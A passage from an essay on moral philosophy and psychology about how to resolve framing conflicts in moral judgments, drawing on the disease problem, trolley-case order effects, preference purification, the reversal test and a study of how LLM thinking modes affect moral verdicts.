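For the disease problem, the corresponding range for the sure program is 22% to 72%. Someone who firmly believes that a government should never gamble with lives will choose the sure program under both wordings, but people whose choice changes with the wording may have no firm view. The first group's opinions are a poor guide to what the others would think on reflection.

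People who choose consistently can still be wrong. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their third assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every framing. For example, some people may ignore which of two payments is the default but always take the smaller one because it comes sooner, even though by their own standards they should wait.

The assumption fails for moral verdicts whenever consistent choosers disagree. Two employees who consistently make opposite choices about a pension can both be right about what they prefer. But if one of the disease programs is morally better, then by the formula's figures either 44% or 56% of the consistent choosers are mistaken about which one it is.

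### Is there a true preference to recover?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people who choose inconsistently have a true preference. They criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the errors. They argue that this method imagines a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an ordinary person's psychology. In one experiment they discuss, students' median value for a coffee mug was $7.12 when they were selling it and $3.12 when they were choosing between the mug and money. The gap seems irrational, but we cannot tell from it which value is the irrational one.

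They illustrate the point with Joe, an imaginary man who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has unlimited information, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasoning does not rank the two, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. Removing every error from Joe's reasoning therefore might not uncover a preference.

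Their other example concerns the statistician Leonard Savage. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. He redescribed all four options as draws from the same 100 lottery tickets, noticed that the options in each pair differed on only 11 tickets, and reversed his second preference. He said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no reason to think that this particular line of reasoning led to the one correct answer.

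Unambiguous choice is not open to this objection, since it refers only to what people choose. Bernheim himself has come to regard "true preferences" as a fiction. He thinks that people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights can vary with the context. If he is right, two conflicting choices may both be genuine judgments, so a conflict does not prove that either was a mistake. The objection is more serious for estimates of what inconsistent employees really want. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks such people have no preferences worth counting can count only those of the consistent choosers.

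Kahneman makes a related claim in a remark reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. He tells readers that their moral feelings attach "to descriptions of reality rather than to reality itself", and that they have no compelling intuitions to help them solve the problem.

### Preferences and moral verdicts

Infante and colleagues accept that some inconsistent choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies often sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to find the cheapest. The tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customers think, but there is no similar standard for ranking cake and fruit. Whether the objection applies to a moral question depends on which of these cases the question resembles.

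Unlike a preference, which belongs to the person who has it, a moral verdict is supposed to be true of the case. If moral questions have answers that don't depend on the judge, one disease program may be better even though the respondent has no hidden opinion about it, just as one tariff may be cheaper even though a confused customer has no idea which. Suspending judgment then means admitting ignorance, and it makes sense to keep looking for the answer. If moral verdicts only express the judge's own values, and those values don't rank the two programs, there may be no answer to find.

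Kahneman's remark is about feelings, so it does not settle this. A feeling that responds to the word "die" is poor evidence about the programs, but one of them may still be better. The remark also fits some moral feelings better than others. Many people disapprove of pushing the man in the trolley problem just as strongly whichever case they see first, so order effects give no reason to think that their disapproval is attached only to a description.

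The difference between preferences and verdicts also weakens the main argument for unambiguous choice. Bernheim defends deference to people's choices on two grounds: it is their own life, and nobody else has direct access to how they feel. Neither ground applies to someone judging what should happen to 600 strangers. It would be presumptuous to tell a woman that she is wrong to prefer apples to pears, but telling her that she is wrong about the disease programs is ordinary moral disagreement. A criterion that never overrules choices is attractive for measuring a person's welfare, but it has no special authority over moral verdicts. For example, it would let a slaveholder keep all his verdicts if they stayed the same under every framing.

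### When someone has to act

A health official can suspend judgment about which disease program is better, but she still has to choose, because if she adopts neither, all 600 people will presumably die. Unambiguous choice rules out doing nothing, since hardly anyone would prefer that to either program under any wording, but it does not rank the two programs.

The official could pick one of the unranked options. Doing this once is harmless, but a series of such picks can lead to a worse outcome. A person whose verdicts flip when the sure program saves between 150 and 300 people might give up a program that saves 200 for the gamble, and later give up the gamble for a program that saves 190. Each swap is between unranked options, but the result is ten fewer people saved, which is worse under every framing. Bernheim and Rangel's proof does not rule this out, because it covers only planners who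 never switch to an option unless it is at least as good by an equally strict test. The official could adopt that policy and keep her original pick until something unambiguously better came along, but she may have made that pick only because of the wording.

If she wants to follow public opinion, she could average people's answers under the two wordings or count only the consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck suggest that counting consistent voters may be best when support for a referendum changes with its wording, because an even mix of wordings pulls the result toward 50%. Suppose that 80% (*H*) would vote yes under one wording and 64% (*L*) under the other. The even mix gives 72%, but 76% of consistent voters would vote yes, so the two methods disagree if the proposal needs 75% to pass. Under simple majority rule they always agree, because *L* exceeds 1 − *H* exactly when the average of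 *H* and *L* is above one half. In the disease problem, both methods favor the gamble, with 53% on average and 56% among consistent choosers. Neither lead is large enough to rely on with samples of this size.

She could also choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss. For the person with cutoffs of 150 and 300, the gamble is worth about as much as saving 150 people for certain under "saved" and 300 under "die". If the "saved" framing is the reliable one, choosing the gamble over a program that saves 200 loses the equivalent of 50 lives. If the "die" framing is reliable, choosing the sure program loses the equivalent of 100, so this method favors the gamble. Unlike a count of verdicts, the method takes account of how strongly each framing favors an option. However, anyone can change the result by adding one sufficiently extreme framing.

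A compromise is possible where the answer is a matter of degree, such as the length of a prison sentence, but not where an official has to adopt one of two programs. In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Kahneman discussed how people favor different punishments for business fraud when they consider it alone than when they compare it with crimes that cause bodily injury. He saw a "genuine dilemma" between the demand for coherence and the need to avoid imposing principles on people that go against their own judgments. He and his colleagues proposed measuring people's outrage at each crime in isolation and using it as one input in setting the punishment.

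Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest procedure, which they call regularisation. A doctor, for example, may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. The doctor can fit the answers to a consistent model of decision-making and act on the result, without claiming that the patient secretly held the preferences in the model. The official can do the same with the public's answers, but she has to choose the model herself. The programs tie on expected deaths, so her model must also include an attitude to risk. She can then adopt a program without claiming to have discovered that it is better.

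## Finding which framing caused the error

An official who chooses a program this way still doesn't know which wording misled the public. She can't find out from the answers alone, but she could consider which verdict is harder to defend, or whether the cause of either one gives reason to doubt it.

### Dropping the less tenable verdict

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar use the term "moral consistency reasoning" for the way people resolve conflicts between their judgments about particular cases. They intend their account to describe both how people reason and how they should. They argue that someone who notices such a conflict should "revise the less tenable response" (quoted in Rehren and Blunden).

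Their main example, retold in Paulo's *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019), comes from Norway under German occupation. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The family began to nurse him, but the Nazis would kill them all if they found out. The mother reluctantly concluded that they had to give him up. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family to do if he were in the same position in Oslo. The idea of sacrificing Marius repelled her, and because she could see no moral difference between the two cases, she decided that her family had to save Jan.

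These are two different cases, not two framings of one case, but the conflict has the same structure as in the disease problem. The mother could not consistently accept that it was right to give up Jan, that it would be wrong to give up Marius, and that the cases were morally alike.

Campbell and Kumar's model has five steps, in which people alternate between quick intuition and slower reasoning. Paulo illustrates the steps with the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins a new suit, but may spend money on luxuries when that money could feed a starving child abroad.

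1. People judge each case intuitively. They feel a duty to save the drowning child and none to feed the starving one.
2. They notice that the cases are similar but their judgments differ, and look for a difference that would justify this, such as distance. They then consult their intuition about distance, and most do not feel that it matters in itself.
3. Having found no justification, they feel the inconsistency as a discomfort and want to resolve it.
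4. They either revise the less tenable judgment, which ends the process, or think of another possible difference. For example, many other people could feed the starving child.
5. They test the new difference on a new case and start again. Singer imagined other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. If the duty to save the drowning child is as strong as before, the existence of other possible helpers does not justify the original judgments.

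Most of this procedure is a search for a moral difference. Only the revision in step 4 settles which judgment to drop, and that choice depends entirely on what "less tenable" means. Singer expected his readers to change their minds about the starving child. They would be just as consistent if they decided instead that they could let the child in the pond drown, though hardly anyone would accept that.

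In the Norwegian case, the opposite resolution is easier to take seriously. Campbell himself allows that the mother might have said that, despite her love for her son, the family in Oslo would have to give him up. Paulo points out that the answer may depend on whether one sees the situation as helping someone in danger or protecting one's family. It may also depend on whether the mother counts Jan as one of her own people.

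In Paulo's more formal reconstruction of the mother's reasoning, she changes her mind about Jan because she was much more certain about Marius. That certainty may be a poor guide, because both verdicts protected her own relatives. Hiding Jan, a stranger, would have put her family at risk, whereas hiding Marius, her son, would have put strangers at risk. If partiality produced both verdicts, her certainty about Marius is no better evidence than her fear for her household. To check, she could ask what a family she had never met should do for a fugitive she had never met. She might still conclude that they should hide him, which would give her a better reason for hiding Jan.

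### Confidence, stability and fit

The simplest reading of "less tenable" is "held with less confidence". If someone is sure an act is wrong when it is framed one way, and only mildly inclined to approve of it when it is framed another way, it seems sensible to keep the judgment that it is wrong.

But the framing can also affect confidence. In one of several examples Andow collects from research on the trolley problem, people judged four cases, starting with either the most or the least acceptable. One case received an average rating of 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 6. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5, so the typical verdict stayed the same, but people were nearly neutral in one order and held a fairly firm opinion in the other. Across the four cases, the order moved ratings by between 0.74 and 0.95 standard deviations.

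A simple model shows what someone assumes by trusting the stronger verdict. Let *t* be the rating that a person would give if neither framing had any influence. One framing raises the rating by *b*₁ and the other lowers it by *b*₂, so the observed ratings are

*r*₁ = *t* + *b*₁ and *r*₂ = *t* − *b*₂

Suppose the ratings are 6 and 3 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, so the person strongly approves under one framing and mildly disapproves under the other. If the framings shift the ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions, *t* is 4.5 and the person really approves. But if the second framing has no influence and the first adds 3 points, *t* is 3 and the person really disapproves. Two ratings can't determine the three unknowns *t*, *b*₁ and *b*₂. Going with the stronger verdict means assuming that *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equal in size, and a reasoner who knew that would already know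 a good deal about which framing caused the error.

A verdict might instead be less tenable because it is less stable. Andow cites evidence that people tend to be more confident about the cases on which their yes-or-no answers don't change with the order. This would happen even if framing affected all ratings equally. A one-point shift from 4.5 to 3.5 crosses the midpoint, but a one-point shift from 6.5 to 5.5 does not. Strong opinions flip less often because they start further from the midpoint, which is not evidence that they are true.

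Campbell and Kumar cite order effects as evidence that people engage in consistency reasoning. On their account, people who have just condemned pushing the man judge flipping the switch more harshly because they see no relevant difference between the two. Rehren and Blunden reply that none of the three papers Campbell and Kumar cite studied consistency reasoning, and that there are other explanations, including Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory that the push draws attention to the killing. Even if Campbell and Kumar are right, the experiments show only which opinion people are more willing to change.

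The remaining possibility is that the less tenable verdict is the one that fits worse with the person's other beliefs. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied what people do when a verdict conflicts with a principle. Most people agree that in matters of life and death one should always "take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most also think it is wrong to kill a patient and use his organs to save five others.

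In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of short stories online. The last story was the organ transplant for one group and a story that raised no moral question for the other. Everyone then rated several statements, including the principle about saving the most lives, on a slider. The slider had no numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat an earlier answer. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again. The transplant group agreed with the principle less than the other group, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

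A second experiment, with 117 people who completed both parts, found the same pattern. It also included people who did not rate the principle until the second part. Among them, a randomly chosen person who had not read about the transplant had a 67% chance of agreeing with the principle more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had, where 50% would mean no effect. So people seem to have revised the principle without anyone asking them about it.

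About two thirds of the participants in each experiment dropped out between its two parts, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of participants who returned. Horne and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may not have realized that "whatever means necessary" included killing. If so, the story may have shown them what the principle meant rather than persuaded them to give up something they believed.

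Participants in these experiments gave up the principle, but they had no chance to change their verdict on the transplant, because they judged it before they saw the principle and never judged it again. A utilitarian could say that they noticed a real inconsistency but corrected the wrong belief. Testing a belief by how well it fits with other beliefs is also only as reliable as those other beliefs. A slaveholder who felt a moment of moral doubt about one of his slaves would find that the doubt fitted badly with his other beliefs.

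Andow recommends that philosophers ignore how strong their intuitions are and consider only which answer those intuitions favor, though he doubts that people can fully do this. In a framing conflict, following his advice leaves two opposite answers of equal weight. To break such a tie, he suggests finding out how many people share each intuition and asking whether one of the intuitions can be explained away.

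### Explanations that discredit one side

A *debunking explanation* gives reason to doubt a verdict by identifying what caused it. Every verdict has some cause, so the explanation has to identify one that would have led to the same verdict whether or not the verdict was true. To settle a framing conflict, the explanation must also apply to only one of the two verdicts.

Suppose a reasoner initially thinks that the sure program and the gamble are equally likely to be the better one. Under the first wording, a judge picks the better program 70% of the time. Under the second, the judge picks the sure program 90% of the time, whichever is better. The judge chooses the gamble under the first wording and the sure program under the second. The second verdict was equally likely whichever program is better, so the reasoner can ignore it and conclude that there is a 70% chance that the gamble is better.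 If the verdict under the first wording also turns out not to depend on which program is better, the probability goes back to 50%.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which explains the disease problem by the starting point that each wording suggests, discredits both verdicts in this way. The theory uses a curve for how much people value gains and losses, and the curve flattens as either gets larger. For illustration, suppose that saving *x* lives is worth √*x* and losing *x* lives is worth −2√*x*, and ignore the theory's adjustments to probabilities:

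| Wording | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 |
| Deaths | −2√400 = −40 | ⅔ × −2√600 ≈ −32.7 |

The sure program has the higher value in the first row, and the gamble has the higher value in the second. The same curve produces both choices, so anyone who uses it as a reason to reject one must also reject the other. Someone might object that the curve should be a straight line, because the six hundredth death is as bad as the first. The two programs would then tie, and neither verdict would be correct.

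*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes research on California electricity customers that has the same limitation. One group had much more reliable service than the other. The researchers offered each group six combinations of reliability and price, including the one it already had. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% kept their own service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. People seem to have favored whatever they had. This is a reason to doubt both groups' answers, but it doesn't show which service was the better value.

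In another experiment, people imagined inheriting money and choosing among four investments. Some read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. The others read a version with no existing investment. An investment was much more popular when it was the existing one. A preference for the status quo can explain the extra popularity. That explanation applies only to the version with an existing investment, so a reasoner can discount the extra popularity there.

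### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They wanted a way to detect it in moral arguments, where nobody can test a version of the world that has no status quo. Their main example is a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Many people think the overall consequences would be bad, for instance because people might invent worse weapons or only the rich would benefit.

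In the reversal test, we ask these people whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a *local optimum*, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. When a quantity can take many values, probably only a few are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people who hold this view should explain why the present level is a local optimum, and that if they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

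Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a quantity as it is. The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because natural selection would have removed worse proportions. The burden of a change may also outweigh its benefits, as it might if the United States switched to the metric system, or the change may be too risky. If everyone became four inches taller, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these reasons applies to intelligence. For example, natural selection favored traits that helped people reproduce on the savanna, but modern life makes different demands.

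The test casts doubt on a pair of judgments without showing which one is wrong, because a preference for the present level could explain the objection to lowering intelligence as well as the objection to raising it. Bostrom and Ord recognize this when they discuss the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried that much longer lives might be worse but did not want shorter ones. In their view, if the council had taken the question seriously, it might have decided that shorter lives were better, that the present length was exactly right, or that longer lives were better after all.

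Bostrom and Ord also propose the *double reversal test*. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence enough to offset the damage. Bostrom and Ord say people should surely use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than they ever were. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. But letting the poison disappear has the same outcome as using the therapy with no poison in the water, so that would have been good too.

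This version turns the dispute into a framing conflict. The same higher level of intelligence seems bad as a proposal to enhance people and good as a recovery from poisoning. It also helps to locate the error, because Bostrom and Ord distinguish two things that "the status quo" can mean: the present level, or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Someone biased toward either would answer the two questions in the same way:

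| | When the poison is about to lower intelligence | When its disappearance is about to raise intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always wants to keep the present level | Intervene | Intervene |
| Someone who always prefers not to intervene | Don't intervene | Don't intervene |
| The answers that Bostrom and Ord expect | Intervene | Don't intervene |

Neither form of the bias explains the answers in the last row, while the view that more intelligence is better than less explains them easily. But either form of the bias would produce the original objection to enhancement. This is a reason to drop the objection and keep the other judgments.

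This argument has some weak points. People might refuse to poison the water because poisoning people is wrong, whatever the results. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difference between acting and allowing may matter morally, and they apply the test only to judgments about consequences. We can avoid the problem by asking whether it would be good news that the poison was disappearing, since nobody would have to do anything. Someone who expects intelligence to lead to worse weapons might sincerely say it would be bad news. That person passes the test but may be wrong for other reasons. Bostrom and Ord also report no survey of how people answer, so the last row of the table rests on their confidence that readers will agree.

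The test applies only to quantities that can go up or down, and they concede that it gives a less definite result for large changes. It can't settle the disease problem, which is a choice between two programs. The two wordings of that problem correspond to the two meanings of the status quo. The "saved" wording starts from what will happen if nobody acts, which is 600 deaths, and the "die" wording starts from the present, when nobody has died. So we can't use a preference for the status quo to tell which wording is misleading until we decide which status quo is the right one.

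### Separating biases from values

The difficulty of finding the error from people's answers is an instance of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They model an agent as having values and a planner, which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns those values into actions. An observer sees only the agent's behavior, and any behavior is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner. The simplest such planner ignores the agent's values and always produces the observed behavior.

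Consider a respondent who picks the sure program under "saved" and the gamble under "die". At least four descriptions of this person fit both choices perfectly:

| What the person values | What is wrong with the person's choices |
|---|---|
| The sure program | Talk of deaths makes the person gamble |
| The gamble | Talk of survivors makes the person too cautious |
| The sure program when the text mentions survivors, the gamble when it mentions deaths | Nothing |
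| The gamble when the text mentions survivors, the sure program when it mentions deaths | The person always chooses the opposite of what he or she values |

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here, because some of the absurd descriptions are about as simple as any that fit. One describes an agent who wants to do exactly what it does and does it perfectly, and another describes an agent with the opposite values who gets everything wrong.

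To separate biases from values, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which behavior alone can't establish. Assuming that people don't care about the wording for its own sake would rule out the third and fourth rows. Assuming that people usually act in line with their values would also rule out the fourth. Choosing between the first two rows takes an assumption about the wordings, for example that people's choices reveal their values when they think in terms of survivors. Goldin and Reck's assumption that consistent choosers choose what they prefer is also a normative assumption. Asking respondents which choice was the mistake doesn't remove the need for such an assumption because, as Bernheim and Rangel argued, the answer is just one more choice.

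The same applies to moral verdicts if we replace a person's values with the correct answer. The double reversal test works because nearly everyone shares its assumptions, including that a level of intelligence is not good just because it is the present one, and that people are right to want to prevent brain damage. In the disease problem, people agree that wording is irrelevant, but they have no comparable agreement about which of the two starting points is correct.

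### Does more thinking settle the conflict?

Another possible assumption about when to trust judgments is that people see the answer more clearly when they think for longer, so the verdict they reach after deliberation is the one to keep. This assumption is useful only if deliberation tends to move people toward the same verdict.

There is little evidence that reflection changes moral judgments. Rehren and Blunden cite a systematic review of experiments that encouraged people to reflect or made reflection harder. Most found no significant effect. An analysis that pooled the largest group of these studies and corrected for unpublished results found no sign that reflection makes people more favorable to sacrificing one person to save several. Almost 80% of the published studies on reasoning and moral judgment used dilemmas of this kind, so reflection may have more effect on other moral questions.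 Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, argue that reasoning can improve attitudes to charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat, but Rehren and Blunden contend that nobody yet knows whether it has caused such changes on a large scale.

Researchers can compare a language model's quick answers with its considered ones. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models with their "thinking" mode, which lets them reason before they answer, either off or at the provider's lowest setting (medium for GPT-5.5). Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. Thinking changed 1% of the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% of GPT-5.5's, 8% of DeepSeek-V3.1's and 9% of Qwen3.5's.

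The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each answer, and thinking changed these labels more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. DeepSeek chose "utilitarian" 43% of the time without thinking and 48% with it. GPT-5.5 chose both "utilitarian" and "deontological" slightly more often with thinking, and the other three models hardly changed. No model's shift was statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that thinking moves models in different directions, and no evidence that it moves them all toward the same framework.

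Thinking did seem to bring the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. On average, 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed on these scenarios without thinking, and 6.7 agreed with it. Madur notes that this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Madur also selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed without thinking, and some of that disagreement was probably chance, since a model's verdict could vary between attempts. Asking again should therefore reduce the disagreement even if thinking had no effect. For the same reason, some disagreement should appear on the scenarios where all five models had agreed, and it did on 4 of those 79.

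The test closest to a framing conflict used ten pairs of scenarios, with each pair describing the same case in different words. Without thinking, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini on nine. With thinking, Claude and DeepSeek dropped to nine, and the others stayed the same. A difference of one pair is too small to show that thinking makes models less consistent, but no model was more consistent with thinking.

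Thinking helped more with another ten cases, each of which came in three versions that differed in a detail such as the person's race or nationality. Without thinking, DeepSeek gave mixed verdicts on three of the ten, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen on two each. With thinking, each model gave mixed verdicts on only one. Madur had no correct answers to compare these verdicts with, so a model that had been lenient toward a citizen and harsh toward an immigrant would score the same whether it became lenient toward both or harsh toward both.

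## Deferring to principles

If thinking longer about a case does not settle a framing conflict, a moral principle might. The reasoner finds a principle that covers the case, keeps the verdict it implies, and drops the other. Suppose a doctor withholds a bad prognosis from a patient who has asked for it. A colleague approves when he thinks of this as sparing her distress, and disapproves when he thinks of it as keeping her in the dark. If he accepts that doctors must answer their patients' questions truthfully, then under this rule he should keep the disapproval.

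The rule works only if the principle favors one of the verdicts. A principle of minimizing expected deaths does not help with the disease problem, because expected deaths are the same under both programs. The reasoner also needs a reason to trust the principle more than the verdicts, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

### The argument for principles

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

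1. When equivalent framings produce opposite verdicts on a case, something morally irrelevant has influenced at least one of the verdicts.
2. Such influences work through the way someone presents the case, for example through its wording, its vividness or its place in a series.
3. A general principle leaves most of these details out, so they have less influence on whether people accept it.
4. When two judgments conflict, people should trust the one that irrelevant influences affect less.
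5. Therefore, if a principle supports one of two conflicting verdicts, people should keep that verdict and drop the other.

Supporters of the argument disagree about what distorts verdicts and which judgments escape the distortion. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) blames evolution. He argues that if common moral intuitions are left over from our evolutionary history, it is unclear why they should have any authority. His main example is the trolley problem. Brain scans had shown more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered pushing a man in front of the trolley than when they considered flipping a switch to divert it. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Singer explains that our ancestors could face situations like the push for eons, whereas diverting a train has been possible for only a century or two,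 too short a time to shape our emotions. He sees no moral importance in how long a way of killing has existed.

*Fresh Air?*, a discussion of these findings, reports Singer's conclusion that they undermine the practice of criticizing a moral principle because it conflicts with common intuitions. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, Singer (2005) applies the same reasoning to the mental shortcuts people use in moral judgment. He argues that once we understand these shortcuts, the familiar objection that utilitarianism clashes with our intuitions loses its force.

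In 2008, the philosopher Michael Huemer recommended relying more on abstract, formal intuitions, such as the judgment that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. He thought that emotion and culture distort these intuitions less than they distort verdicts about cases or many familiar moral rules. But formal intuitions mostly restrict which judgments can go together. In a framing conflict, the relevant formal principle is that one case cannot deserve opposite verdicts. The reasoner already accepts this principle and can satisfy it by giving up either verdict, so it doesn't determine which one to give up.

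In 2014 Joshua Greene, one of the researchers behind the veil-of-ignorance experiments, compared moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Quick emotional reactions work well for familiar problems, because evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to correct them. For unfamiliar problems, he recommended slow, explicit reasoning. He therefore divides judgments by how familiar the problem is, not by how general the judgment is. He could trust a gut reaction about betraying a friend and distrust one about a program to fight an epidemic.

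### Cases as tests of principles

Other philosophers let verdicts about cases decide which principles to accept. Frances Kamm develops principles by comparing closely matched cases, and she tends to give up a principle when it conflicts with a firm verdict. Jeff McMahan allows that principles may explain why particular acts are wrong, but thinks we discover them by starting from verdicts about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes moral theories as developing against a background of existing convictions. On this view, people may reject a theory because its implications for particular cases still seem wrong to them after reflection.

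In his own best-known argument, Singer uses the verdict on the drowning child to support a general principle, as *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out. The principle is that we should prevent bad things from happening when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Yet in a passage that appears in *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, Singer calls the view that we must test moral theories against our intuitions "evidently erroneous". He could reply that the verdict about the child is sound and the verdict about the push is not. But evolution could easily have produced concern for a child in danger nearby too, so his evolutionary explanation of the verdict about the push gives no reason to trust one verdict over the other.

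Some of the evidence in Singer's article also counts against principles. He describes research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who slept together once, used two forms of birth control and were happy with the experience. Most people quickly called it wrong. They mentioned the danger of inbreeding, remembered the birth control, and still called it wrong after running out of reasons. Haidt argues that conscious moral reasoning usually comes after an intuitive verdict and rationalizes it. If people choose their principles this way, the principles will match their first verdict, including any effect the framing had on it.

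Shelly Kagan asked in 2001 why philosophers give verdicts about cases so much weight, and he doubted that anyone had adequately defended the practice. One defense compares verdicts with observations, which can refute a scientific theory. But scientists know a good deal about how eyes work and when they mislead us, and nobody has a comparable account of how we detect by intuition that an act is wrong. His doubt applies to principles as well, since nobody can explain how we detect that a principle is true.

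### Do principles change with the order of the cases?

Experiments can test whether framing has less influence on principles than on verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, which an early account of the project, *Instability of philosophers' judgments* (2011), describes as academics in other fields and people outside academia. The scenarios came in pairs, such as the push and the switch, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups'. It usually changed verdicts on one case in a pair more than on the other, so it also affected whether people judged the two cases alike.

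The participants then judged some general principles, including a version of the doctrine of double effect which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Among the philosophers, 62% endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first, and 46% after seeing the push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had expected this, because people who see the switch first tend to rate the two cases differently, and the doctrine gives them a justification for doing so.

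The order of the relevant cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed a principle about moral luck, but not whether they endorsed one about acts and omissions. The reverse was true of non-philosophers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to repeat the finding with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and either the push case or a "drop" case, in which someone pulls a lever and a person falls through a trap door into the path of the train. They used a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

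The switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the typical verdict went from mildly good to slightly bad. The push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2, and the drop from 4.8 to 4.3. The share of people who rated the switch and the push the same was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first. For the switch and the drop, the share rose from 46% to 70%.

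The drop results are a problem for anyone who wants to use Singer's explanation to dismiss the lower rating of the switch. Opening a trap door with a lever is not an ancient form of violence, yet judging the drop first also made people more likely to treat the two cases alike. Wiegmann and Waldmann's proposed focus on the killing explains this better than an ancient aversion to close-up violence does.

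Neither expertise nor reflection protected philosophers from these effects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

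The effect on principles, by contrast, did not reappear:

| Who endorsed the doctrine of double effect | Switch first | Push or drop first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, 2015 | 59% | 62% |
| Non-philosophers, 2015 | 51% | 58% |

The confidence interval for the philosophers in 2015 extends to at most a 6-point difference in the predicted direction, well short of the original 16 points. The non-philosophers moved in the opposite direction, as they had in 2012, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no explanation for this.

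The first result may still have been real, because the two studies differed. In 2015 the participants judged two disease-type problems before considering any principles, and half of them were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones. They endorsed the doctrine at almost the same rate in both orders (55% and 54%), but with so few people the result is compatible with a 16-point effect.

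So the better evidence favors the argument for principles on this point. The order changed how people compared the two cases, but hardly changed whether philosophers accepted the doctrine that distinguishes them. The choice of cases did have some effect among non-philosophers, since 60% of those who had judged the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had judged the drop. The doctrine concerns means and side effects, and the victim's death is a means in both cases, so the difference between the push and the drop should not matter. Philosophers' endorsement differed by 6 points in the same direction, which was not statistically significant.

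Philosophers did change their minds about a principle concerning harm done face to face. After the drop case, 32% said such harm was morally better than less personal harm, compared with 22% after the push case. Horne and colleagues also found that people revised a principle, but the organ transplant story arguably gave them a reason to do so.

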